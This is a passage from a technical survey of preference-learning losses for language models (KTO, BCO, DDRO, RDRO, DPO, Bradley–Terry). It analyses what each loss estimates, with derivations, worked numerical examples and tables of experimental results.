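This is a straight line in $\sigma(u)$, so its minimum is at one end. The loss pushes $u$ towards plus infinity if $a$ is above one half and towards minus infinity if it is below, so responses with 51% and 99% approval have the same target. KTO's implicit reward therefore estimates only which side of a threshold the approval rate is on. Its magnitude depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and when training stops.

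Giving approved and disapproved responses different weights moves the threshold. When there is one approved response for every ten disapproved, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approved responses 10 to 15 times the weight of disapproved ones. At 10 times the weight, KTO pushes up any response that more than 9.1% of annotators approve of. At 15 times, the threshold is 6.3%.

KTO nevertheless works well as a training method. Among models based on Mistral 7B, human evaluators preferred the KTO model's responses to the dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which turns the loss into the logistic loss and gives it a more informative target, the log-odds. This lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on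 the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

Part of the KTO paper's explanation is that the method's gradient vanishes for responses whose implicit reward is already extreme, so a mislabelled example has little influence. The paper also proves that when annotators contradict each other, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's preference, and acknowledges that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. When a label is almost deterministic, as when code either works or fails, there is little to learn beyond which side of the threshold a response falls on. Researchers still use KTO for code. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds its loss on it.

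In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) keep the logistic loss. Their method, BCO, uses the implicit reward minus a shift $\delta$ as the logit. They prove that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pairs, so a low BCO loss guarantees a low DPO loss.

The shift matters because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the level of its implicit reward. In the example with $\beta=1$ and the pool as the reference, approval odds of 9 for A and 1 for B give a policy that writes A 90% of the time. Its implicit rewards are 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while the approval logits are 2.20 and 0. Shifting both logits by −1.61 gives the implicit rewards. BCO uses one shift for all prompts, so the match is exact only if every prompt needs the same shift.

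Jung and colleagues make a second correction because people approve more often on some prompts than on others. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of the approved responses will be about writing and most of the disapproved ones about code. They train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a response got a thumbs-up, and use its odds to reweight the disapproved responses. This gives the two sets the same mix of prompts and changes the target to $\text{logit}\,a-\text{logit}\,m$. The example then needs a shift of −0.76, and their rule, which takes the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the two sets, gives −0.72.

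In one experiment, GPT-4 compared the responses of a model with 1.6 billion parameters with those of GPT-3.5-turbo. The model won 12.2% of the time when trained with the plain logistic loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the reweighting and 16.2% with both.

One formula covers both methods. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang et al., 2025) interprets common alignment losses as estimates of a divergence between preferred and less-preferred responses. A follow-up, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026), shows that the implicit reward converges to a function of $p_+/p_-$, and the choice of divergence determines which function. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which corresponds to the logistic loss, it is the logarithm. For total variation, which gives a loss linear in $\sigma(u)$ like KTO's, it is a step function that jumps where the ratio is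 1.

### Direct density ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki aim at a different target, the distribution of approved responses itself. Their method, DDRO, starts from the mixture in the previous section, $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p_++(1-t)\,p_-$, which holds if the reference model wrote the labelled responses and the approval rate $t$ is the same for every prompt. Three steps follow:

1. Rearrange the mixture to $p_-/p_+=(\pi_{\text{ref}}/p_+-t)/(1-t)$.
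2. Put the policy in place of the unknown $p_+$, which gives the policy's own version of the ratio, $g_\theta=(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-t)/(1-t)$.
3. Fit $g_\theta$ to the true ratio with the logistic loss, which averages $\log(1+g_\theta)$ over the approved responses and $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ over the disapproved ones.

The loss is lowest when $g_\theta$ equals $p_-/p_+$, and then the policy equals $p_+$. In the example, it writes A 64.3% of the time.

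Since $p_+=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,a/m$, the log-ratio of this policy to its reference is $\log a-\log m$. DDRO therefore learns the logarithm of the approval probability, whereas BCO learns the log-odds. The two are close when approval is rare, but the gap grows as approval becomes more common. Under DDRO, the ratio of policy to reference probability is 1.1 times as high for a response with 99% approval as for one with 90% approval. Under BCO with $\beta=1$, it is 11 times as high.

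Higuchi and Suzuki found that training with this loss was unstable, with spikes in the gradient. One cause of the instability is the term for disapproved responses, which goes to infinity as $\pi_\theta$ approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}/t$. They stabilised training by passing each term of the loss through $\log\sigma$. They also added a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the loss but left it out of the gradient, so it does not affect training.

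The stabilising function changes the estimand. Let $\eta=p_+/(p_++p_-)$ be the true probability that a response is an approved one when the two sets have equal weight, and let $h=1/(1+g_\theta)$ be the policy's version of it. The original terms are $-\log h$ and $-\log(1-h)$, and the best $h$ is $\eta$. With the extra function they become $-\log(1+h)$ and $-\log(2-h)$. Since $(1+h)/3$ and $(2-h)/3$ sum to one, the loss is now lowest when $(1+h)/3=\eta$, or

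$$h=3\eta-1,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. So if a response is at least twice as common among the approved responses as among the disapproved, the target is the same as if nobody had ever disapproved of it. In the example, the share of A rises from 64% to 71%, the most that the ceiling $\pi_{\text{ref}}/t$ allows.

### Bounding the ratio

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that DDRO's stabilised loss no longer has its theoretical guarantee. They trace the instability to the ratio $p_-/p_+$, which has no upper limit. Their method, RDRO, compares the approved responses with a mixture of both sets:

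$$\frac{p_+}{\alpha\,p_++(1-\alpha)\,p_-}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is the true approval rate and the reference model wrote the responses, the denominator is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the ratio is $a/m$. The bound then just means that no response can have an approval rate above 100%.

With $T=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, RDRO's loss is $(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^T)-T$ for an approved response and $(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^T)$ for a disapproved one. The approved term raises a response's probability until it reaches $1/\alpha$ times its reference value, and lowers it if it goes above that. This limits how far the policy can drift from the reference, so RDRO has no separate penalty. RDRO's target is $p_+$, as in the original version of DDRO.

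### The 2026 experiments

Takahashi and colleagues compared the three methods on two datasets, using four instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3. The first dataset, UF-G, is drawn from the UltraFeedback collection and has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 non-preferred responses. Most of its prompts have only one kind of response. The second, MIX-14K, splits pairs from three sources into 6,750 preferred and 6,750 non-preferred responses, so every prompt has both kinds.

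The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, averaged over three training runs. An AI judge compares each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a statistical adjustment removes the advantage of longer answers. DPO and SimPO, a related method, used the original pairs from which MIX-14K was built.

| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
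| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Original pairs | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Original pairs | SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for every model, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO did about as well as DDRO. The pairwise methods were clearly better on the Qwen models and somewhat worse on the Llama models. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both kinds of response for each prompt makes MIX-14K easier, which would leave less room for the methods to differ.

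The comparison with KTO is less secure. Higuchi and Suzuki also trained on UF-G, with older models and a different judge, and there KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval for all four models, by 13 to 15 percentage points. They trained KTO at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, which Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, while Takahashi and colleagues used a tenth of that for every method. But a low learning rate probably does not explain the 9.3% for Llama 8B. The same model got only 19% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 67% after KTO training on MIX-14K, so training seems to have damaged it.

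Takahashi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the share of preferred responses in each dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and then tried other values. RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tested on UF-G and performed comparably on MIX-14K. This robustness makes sense because the relative ratio increases with $p_+/p_-$ whatever $\alpha$ is. A wrong $\alpha$ changes how far the policy moves, but within a prompt the policy still favours the responses with higher approval.

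### Consistent for which target?

A method is statistically consistent if its estimate converges to the target as the amount of data grows. Both density-ratio papers describe the target as the true human preference and present consistency as an advantage over methods that assume the Bradley–Terry model. Takahashi and colleagues specify that "true human preference" means the distribution $p_+$ that an annotator's labels define, not a preference that all people share.

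By the identity at the start of this section, $p_+$ is the pool with each response weighted by its approval rate. A policy that matches $p_+$ still produces many responses that people disapprove of. Its average approval rate is $m+\operatorname{Var}(a)/m$, where the variance is taken over the pool. The next table gives the optimal policies for the example, with A and B equally likely under the reference.

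| Loss | Log-ratio to the reference, up to a prompt constant | Share of A | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference itself) | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| DDRO (original loss) and RDRO | $\log a$ | 64% | 76% |
| DDRO (stabilised loss) | $\log a$, exaggerated | 71% | 79% |
| BCO with $\beta=1$ | $\text{logit}\,a$ | 90% | 86% |
| KTO with equal weights | A step at $a=0.5$ | 100% | 90% |

The two consistent losses improve approval the least. This is acceptable if the aim is to imitate approved responses and keep their variety, but a developer who wants the highest approval rate would be estimating the wrong quantity.

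Convergence to $p_+$ also requires that the reference model wrote the labelled responses. In both datasets, other models wrote most or all of them. UF-G's name matches that of a dataset that Jung and colleagues built from GPT-3.5-turbo's responses, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. If UF-G was built the same way, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its responses, while the reference models were Qwen and Llama. Suppose the pool in the example stays half A and half B, but the reference model writes A only 20% of the time. The ratios $a/m$ are 1.29 and 0.71, and multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 26% and 57%. These add up to 83% rather than 100%, so no policy can match both ratios.

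A similar problem arises when the approval rate varies between prompts. In Jung and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo data, thumbs-up and thumbs-down were roughly balanced on general chat, but thumbs-up were much rarer on question answering. Suppose 70% of all labels are approvals, and one hard prompt has two equally common responses with approval rates of 45% and 25%. With $\alpha=0.7$, RDRO's target ratios are 0.64 and 0.36. The loss pushes both responses below their reference probabilities, and with limited data the policy can meet these targets by moving probability to unlabelled responses. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a constant approval rate may fail on both datasets, and suggest estimating a separate $\alpha$ for each prompt.

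When the assumptions do hold, the guarantee bounds the squared difference between the policy's probabilities and $p_+$. DDRO's bound includes a factor of one over the square of the smallest probability of any approved response, which is extremely large for text. RDRO improves the bound by removing that factor. But a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. A policy that gave all such responses a probability of zero would have a squared error of only about $10^{-60}$. A small squared error is therefore weak evidence that a policy writes good long answers.

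Approval data has only one number per response, so it cannot record cyclic preferences any more than the Bradley–Terry model can. The case for avoiding that model rests on an example in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with the same probability. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often and the developer sorts the results into a chosen set and a rejected set, each response is equally common in both. DDRO then leaves the policy at the reference, and so does DPO, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the three responses are equal.

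## What pairwise comparisons recover when the Bradley-Terry model holds

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73%, and C to A 88%. A network trained on their choices with the pairwise loss converges to scores of 0, 1 and 2, plus an arbitrary constant that is the same for all three.

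Researchers have read such scores as a latent utility, as the logarithm of a distribution that the annotator has in mind, and as a log density ratio. The same numbers can fit all three descriptions, which make different claims about where the numbers come from. (The next section covers preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, including those of mixed groups of annotators.)

### A utility measured against noise

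Let $\omega$ be the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $h=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ the model's prediction. As with the logistic loss, the average loss on this pair is lowest at $h=\omega$. Over all pairs, Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}}c(y,y')\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y,y')\,\|\,h(y,y')\big),$$

where $c$ is the comparison distribution. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting the scores equal to the utilities makes every divergence zero at once, so the weights $c$ do not affect the answer. A developer who shows annotators A and B in 98% of comparisons would get the same scores as one who shows all three pairs equally often, though C's score would take many more labels to pin down.

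The annotators' inconsistency sets the unit of these scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that produces the model. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $s$, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted gap between two responses is their utility gap divided by $s$, as it was for approval logits. A score gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which could reflect a small utility difference that they judge consistently or a large one that they judge erratically.

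If the biases are normally distributed, the result is Louis Thurstone's model instead of Bradley–Terry. If B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B equally often, Thurstone's model predicts that C beats A 89% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 88%. The choice of the logistic curve is partly a convention, because even with the other two probabilities known exactly, it would take about 4,000 comparisons of A and C for that difference to reach two standard errors.

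The Bradley-Terry model rests on one strong assumption, that a single score per response is enough to determine every pairwise probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores. For ten responses, nine free scores must determine 45 probabilities.

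### Linking the responses

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. The loss then determines the score gap within each pair but not the gap between the pairs, so adding 100 to the scores of both C and D would leave the loss unchanged. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for determining every gap. If each response is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points, a path of lines must connect every response to every other.

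Reward-model data falls far short of this. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ comparisons.

The network has to supply the missing links by giving similar scores to responses with similar internal representations. Sun and colleagues prove that a network of this kind recovers the true utility differences as the data grow, if utility is a smooth function of the representation and few comparisons are nearly unanimous. Near-unanimous pairs are a problem because a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the score gap. The score gap between two responses is 4.6 when 99% of annotators agree on which is better and 6.9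 when 99.9% do.

Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset links responses in this looser sense. For any two candidate score functions, they divide the average squared difference between the score gaps the functions assign to the training pairs by the variance of the functions' disagreement over the test responses. The dataset's connectivity is the smallest such ratio across all pairs of candidate functions. If it is near zero, two functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree about the test responses.

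One study trained four linear scorers on representations from Llama 3.1 8B, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. It then tested all four on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using fresh labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
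| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but outperforms the first two datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the four datasets differ in many other ways. For example, the first two focus on safety, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on prompts like its own.

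Annotators almost always compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves the prompt constant undetermined. Sun and colleagues tried comparing responses to different prompts, which would determine it. They argue that such pairs differ more in utility, so annotators mislabel fewer of them. In their model, 67.5% of labels are correct when the spread of utilities has the same scale as the annotators' noise, and 84% are correct when the spread is about three times the noise. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality.

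The annotator in those experiments was another reward model with simulated errors, so it could always compare two scores, even for responses to different prompts. If developers had trained that model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the constant it added to every score for a given prompt would have been arbitrary. It is also unclear what a person should answer when asked whether a good poem is better than a correct sum.

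### The annotator's implicit preference distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the Luce choice rule, a model from psychology. It assumes that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y)+p^*(y')}.$$

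Their first theorem states that if the comparisons cover every pair, the pairwise loss is lowest when $e^{r}$ is proportional to $p^*$. In the example, $p^*$ is 9.0% for A, 24.5% for B and 66.5% for C.

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which each "response" is a number between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator's $p^*$ has a narrow peak at −2.5, containing two fifths of the probability, and a wider one at 2.5 with the rest. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly, generated choices with the Luce rule and trained a small network on them. The network's scores, once exponentiated and normalised, closely reproduced both peaks. Because the pairs were drawn uniformly, the peaks came from the choices and not from how often each number appeared. The simulation confirms the theorem, but it cannot show that people have such a distribution, because the choices were generated to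 follow the rule.

The theorem is also less of a discovery than it may seem, because the Luce rule is the Bradley–Terry model with $u=\log p^*$. Any scores whose exponentials have a finite total define a $p^*$ after normalization, and with finitely many responses the total is always finite. So no set of comparisons could show that an annotator has utilities but no implicit preference distribution.

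Dumoulin and colleagues cite psychology experiments that use people's choices as one step of an algorithm that eventually samples from $p^*$. But with suitable proposals, the algorithm would sample from normalised $e^u$ for anyone whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The experiments therefore make $p^*$ observable, but they don't show that it causes the choices.

The idea is testable only if $p^*$ must also match something else, such as the text the annotator would write. Dumoulin and colleagues show that such a match is implausible for text. They trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as the $p^*$ of a simulated annotator. This annotator would almost never write a short sentence, yet under the Luce rule it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons. Each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability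 by a number below one, so any particular long sentence is improbable even when long sentences are common as a group. They consider this preference unrealistic and note that human feedback tends to favour longer responses slightly. When they adjusted the rule for length, the simulated annotator preferred the shorter sentence in 5% of comparisons.

The same difficulty arises in reverse when a developer turns fitted scores into a distribution over text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Gibberish would make up almost all of the resulting distribution unless it scored hundreds of points lower than sensible answers. The usual reinforcement learning objective largely avoids this by multiplying $e^{r}$ by the probabilities of a reference policy, which rarely produces gibberish.

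Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a paper later revised as *Beyond RLHF* (2025), separate the two assumptions involved. One is that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The other is that its scores reveal the language model that developers should be aiming for, $\pi^*$:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^*(y'\mid x)^\gamma}.$$

The reward is then $\gamma\log\pi^*$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The comparisons cannot determine $\gamma$, so the developer has to choose it. The target model in the example writes C 66.5% of the time with $\gamma=1$ and 86.7% of the time with $\gamma=0.5$, but each target, with its own $\gamma$, implies exactly the same preferences.

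The second assumption has practical consequences. If the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, standard reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$ converges to a policy that writes A 44% of the time, B 15% and C 41%. If the target is $\pi^*$ with $\gamma=1$, the policy should write A only 9% of the time, and more data won't correct the error. Yun and colleagues derive training methods that converge to $\pi^*$, one of which adds an entropy term to the usual objective. In their experiments, these methods generally did better than standard ones at summarisation. These results are evidence that the methods work, but they don't establish that annotators' choices come from a target language model.

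### Positives and negatives from independent sources

In the density-ratio reading, a developer draws the chosen response from $p_+$ and the rejected one from $p_-$, independently given the prompt. The score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, as derived earlier from InfoNCE. Pukdee and colleagues proved, as half of a theorem, that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry model.

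Conversely, if a set of preferences fits the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preferences. The negatives can come from any distribution $\mu$ that gives every response some probability, and the positives from $\mu e^{r}$, normalised. The log ratio of positive to negative probability is then $r$ minus a constant.

If $\mu$ gives A, B and C a third each, the positives are 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%, which is the implicit preference distribution $p^*$ from the previous example. If $\mu$ is 80%, 10% and 10%, the positives are 44%, 15% and 41%. A scorer trained on either dataset would learn the same utilities. So $p^*$ is the distribution of positives when the negatives are uniform.

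The converse constructs a different dataset with the same preference probabilities, so it does not imply that the original comparisons came from independent sources. A developer can use it to design data that teaches a target score $r^*$, by choosing any convenient distribution of negatives and sampling positives in proportion to $e^{r^*}$ times that distribution. Pukdee and colleagues warn against assuming independence when developers make the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The two responses then resemble each other, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

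### Why human comparisons are not independent

A short calculation shows that ordinary human comparisons also break independence. Suppose a developer draws both responses independently from the pool, and take two responses with $a=e^{u}$ and $b=e^{u'}$. Annotators choose the first over the second with probability $a/(a+b)$ and the second over the first with probability $b/(a+b)$. When both responses are copies of the same one, each copy is chosen half the time. The pool shares cancel, so independence would require

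$$\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{b}{a+b},$$

which simplifies to $(a-b)^2=0$. Independence therefore fails whenever two responses in the pool differ in utility. A developer could restore it by showing each pair with a frequency proportional to $\mu(y)\mu(y')(e^{u(y)}+e^{u(y')})$, but this would require knowing the utilities in advance.

The density ratio between the chosen and rejected sets is then no longer tied to the utility. Write the win rate of a response against the pool as

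$$W(y)=\sum_{y'}q(y')\,\sigma\big(u(y)-u(y')\big),$$

where a comparison with a copy of itself counts as half a win. A response enters the chosen set by coming up first in a pair and winning, or by coming up second and winning. Each happens with probability $q(y)W(y)$. The two sets therefore have the distributions

$$p_+=2\,q\,W,\qquad p_-=2\,q\,(1-W).$$

These are the formulas for approval data, with $W$ as the approval rate and an average of one half on every prompt. A classifier that sees the responses one at a time and learns to separate chosen from rejected converges to

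$$\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}=\log\frac{W}{1-W}=\text{logit}\,W.$$

A model trained with the pairwise loss on the same labels, with the pairs kept together, still converges to the utility. The next table gives both for responses A, B and C. The even pool has equal shares of the three, and the uneven pool is 80% A, 10% B and 10% C.

| Response | Utility (pairwise loss, either pool) | Win rate, even pool | Classifier logit, even pool | Win rate, uneven pool | Classifier logit, uneven pool |
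|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.296 | −0.87 | 0.439 | −0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.662 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 0.704 | 0.87 | 0.828 | 1.57 |

Making A more common raises all three logits because each response now faces weaker competition. B's logit rises from 0 to 0.67, even though annotators' opinion of B hasn't changed. A logit of zero means that a response wins half its comparisons against the pool, so a poor answer can score well on a prompt where most of the pool is worse.

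The classifier also compresses the gaps. Differentiating $\text{logit}\,W$ with respect to the utility of a response, with the pool held fixed, gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{logit}\,W}{du}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{y'}\big[\sigma(u-u(y'))\big]}{W(1-W)},$$

where the variance is over opponents drawn from the pool. The result is positive and never exceeds 1. The order of the responses is therefore safe, but the gaps shrink, and they shrink more when a response beats some opponents easily and loses badly to others. In the earlier example, where annotators preferred type A to type B 95% of the time, the gap fell from 2.94 to 1.94.

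There is no compression when annotators compare every response with the same baseline answer. If the baseline has utility $u_0$, a response with utility $u$ has a win rate of $\sigma(u-u_0)$, and the logit of that win rate is $u-u_0$. A classifier trained on these wins and losses then learns each response's utility relative to the baseline.

The density-ratio methods of the previous section, such as that of Takahashi and colleagues, are meant to estimate the preferred distribution $p_+$. If the preferred and non-preferred responses are obtained by splitting pairs drawn from the pool, $p_+$ is $2qW$, which for the even pool is 20% A, 33% B and 47% C. The same annotators' implicit preference distribution is 9% A, 24.5% B and 66.5% C. The term "the preference distribution" can therefore refer to quite different distributions in two papers, even when both use the same comparisons.

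### Classifiers in place of the Bradley–Terry model

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of classifier as a reward model. They split each pair, labelled the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, trained an ordinary classifier on the individual responses and used its logit as the reward. They describe the result as "logits of marginalized probabilities of winning randomized comparisons", which is $\text{logit}\,W$. They justify using it by arguing that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly.

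The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs and used responses from six language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters each, to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers took scores from existing reward models as the true scores and added labelling errors. They compared scorers that were either small networks with fixed text representations as input or a classifier made of decision trees. For each test prompt, they selected the response each scorer rated highest out of 500 and measured how much the true score improved.

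The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry scorers at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They also handled wrong labels better, but the Bradley–Terry scorers did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated errors became less likely as the score gap grew, following the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve, so the model was correct by construction. Since $\text{logit}\,W$ and the utility rank the responses to a prompt identically, best-of-500 selection would give the same result with either if data were unlimited. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how they learn from limited, noisy data.

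Best-of-N selection also ignores the size of the gaps, but reinforcement learning uses it. With the even pool as the reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy produces C 87% of the time if the reward is the utility and 83% if it is $\text{logit}\,W$. A smaller $\beta$ could make up for this difference, but the compression varies from response to response, so no single value corrects it everywhere.

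When annotators or programs give numerical ratings, a developer can train on the ratings themselves or on their differences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores limits how often pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The reverse does not hold, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt can make each score wrong without changing the order.

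Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Training on pairs rather than individual ratings had improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better in experiments on Atari games. Their analysis splits a rating into a part that depends on the response and a part that depends only on the prompt, such as a tendency to mark hard questions severely. If the model cannot represent the prompt's part, training on individual ratings gives biased scores. Subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same prompt removes that part, but when the model can represent it well enough, this may only make the estimates noisier. For linear models, Lee and colleagues prove bounds under which neither approach is always better, and their experiments, which include tasks with language models, show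 the same trade-off.

Lee and colleagues study squared errors on numerical ratings. Their results do not directly test Sun and colleagues' classifiers, but they make it less surprising that the better method changed with label quality. Ma and Collins found a similar difference between classification and ranking in next-word prediction.

### The reward implicit in DPO

A developer can also fit the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $Z(x)$ is the sum of that product over every possible response, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

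$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the pairwise loss, with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

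The implicit reward is therefore $\beta$ times the log density ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

With unlimited data, the implicit reward converges to $u-\beta\log Z(x)$. In the example with $\beta=1$ and an even reference policy, A, B and C have implicit rewards of −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. With the 80/10/10 reference, they have −0.59, 0.41 and 1.41. The differences between rewards equal the differences in utility in both cases, but B's reward is negative in the first and positive in the second. A positive implicit reward means only that the trained policy produces a response more often than the reference does.

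The ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy differs from the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency. With the even pool as the reference and $\beta=1$, the policy ratios are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00, while the ratios of chosen to rejected frequency are 0.42, 1 and 2.38. The policy ratio matches the construction in Pukdee and colleagues' converse, with the reference policy as $\mu$. At $\beta=1$, DPO learns the score that would separate the optimal policy's responses from the reference policy's if a developer drew independent samples from both. Chen and colleagues derive the DPO loss starting from this comparison of the two policies.

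How the trained policy relates to $p^*$ again depends on an assumption about the annotators. If they follow the Luce rule, Dumoulin and colleagues show that DPO converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p^*)^{1/\beta}$, and simulations with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16 matched this prediction. If the annotators instead judge how much each response improves on what the reference policy would be expected to write, the same loss converges to $p^*$ itself. The definition of $p^*$ changes with the assumption, so both accounts can describe the same comparisons and trained policy.

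The derivation doesn't restrict where the responses come from, but comparisons must still link them. Rafailov and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy where possible. When they reuse public data from an unknown model, they first train the reference policy on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

The DPO loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to responses that never appear in a comparison. Suppose D is such a response. A policy could cut the probabilities of A, B and C to a tenth of their values and give the remaining 90% to D. Every log ratio in the loss would fall by the same amount, so the loss would not change. Yun and colleagues add an explicit Kullback–Leibler penalty to their version of the loss, so this shift would increase the loss if the reference policy rarely produces D.

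## What pairwise comparisons recover when the Bradley-Terry model fails

If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model holds only if they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Preferences can even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites such cycles in animals' dominance hierarchies, competitive games and people's judgments. A reward model trained on comparisons like these still converges to some set of scores.

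### The closest Bradley–Terry model

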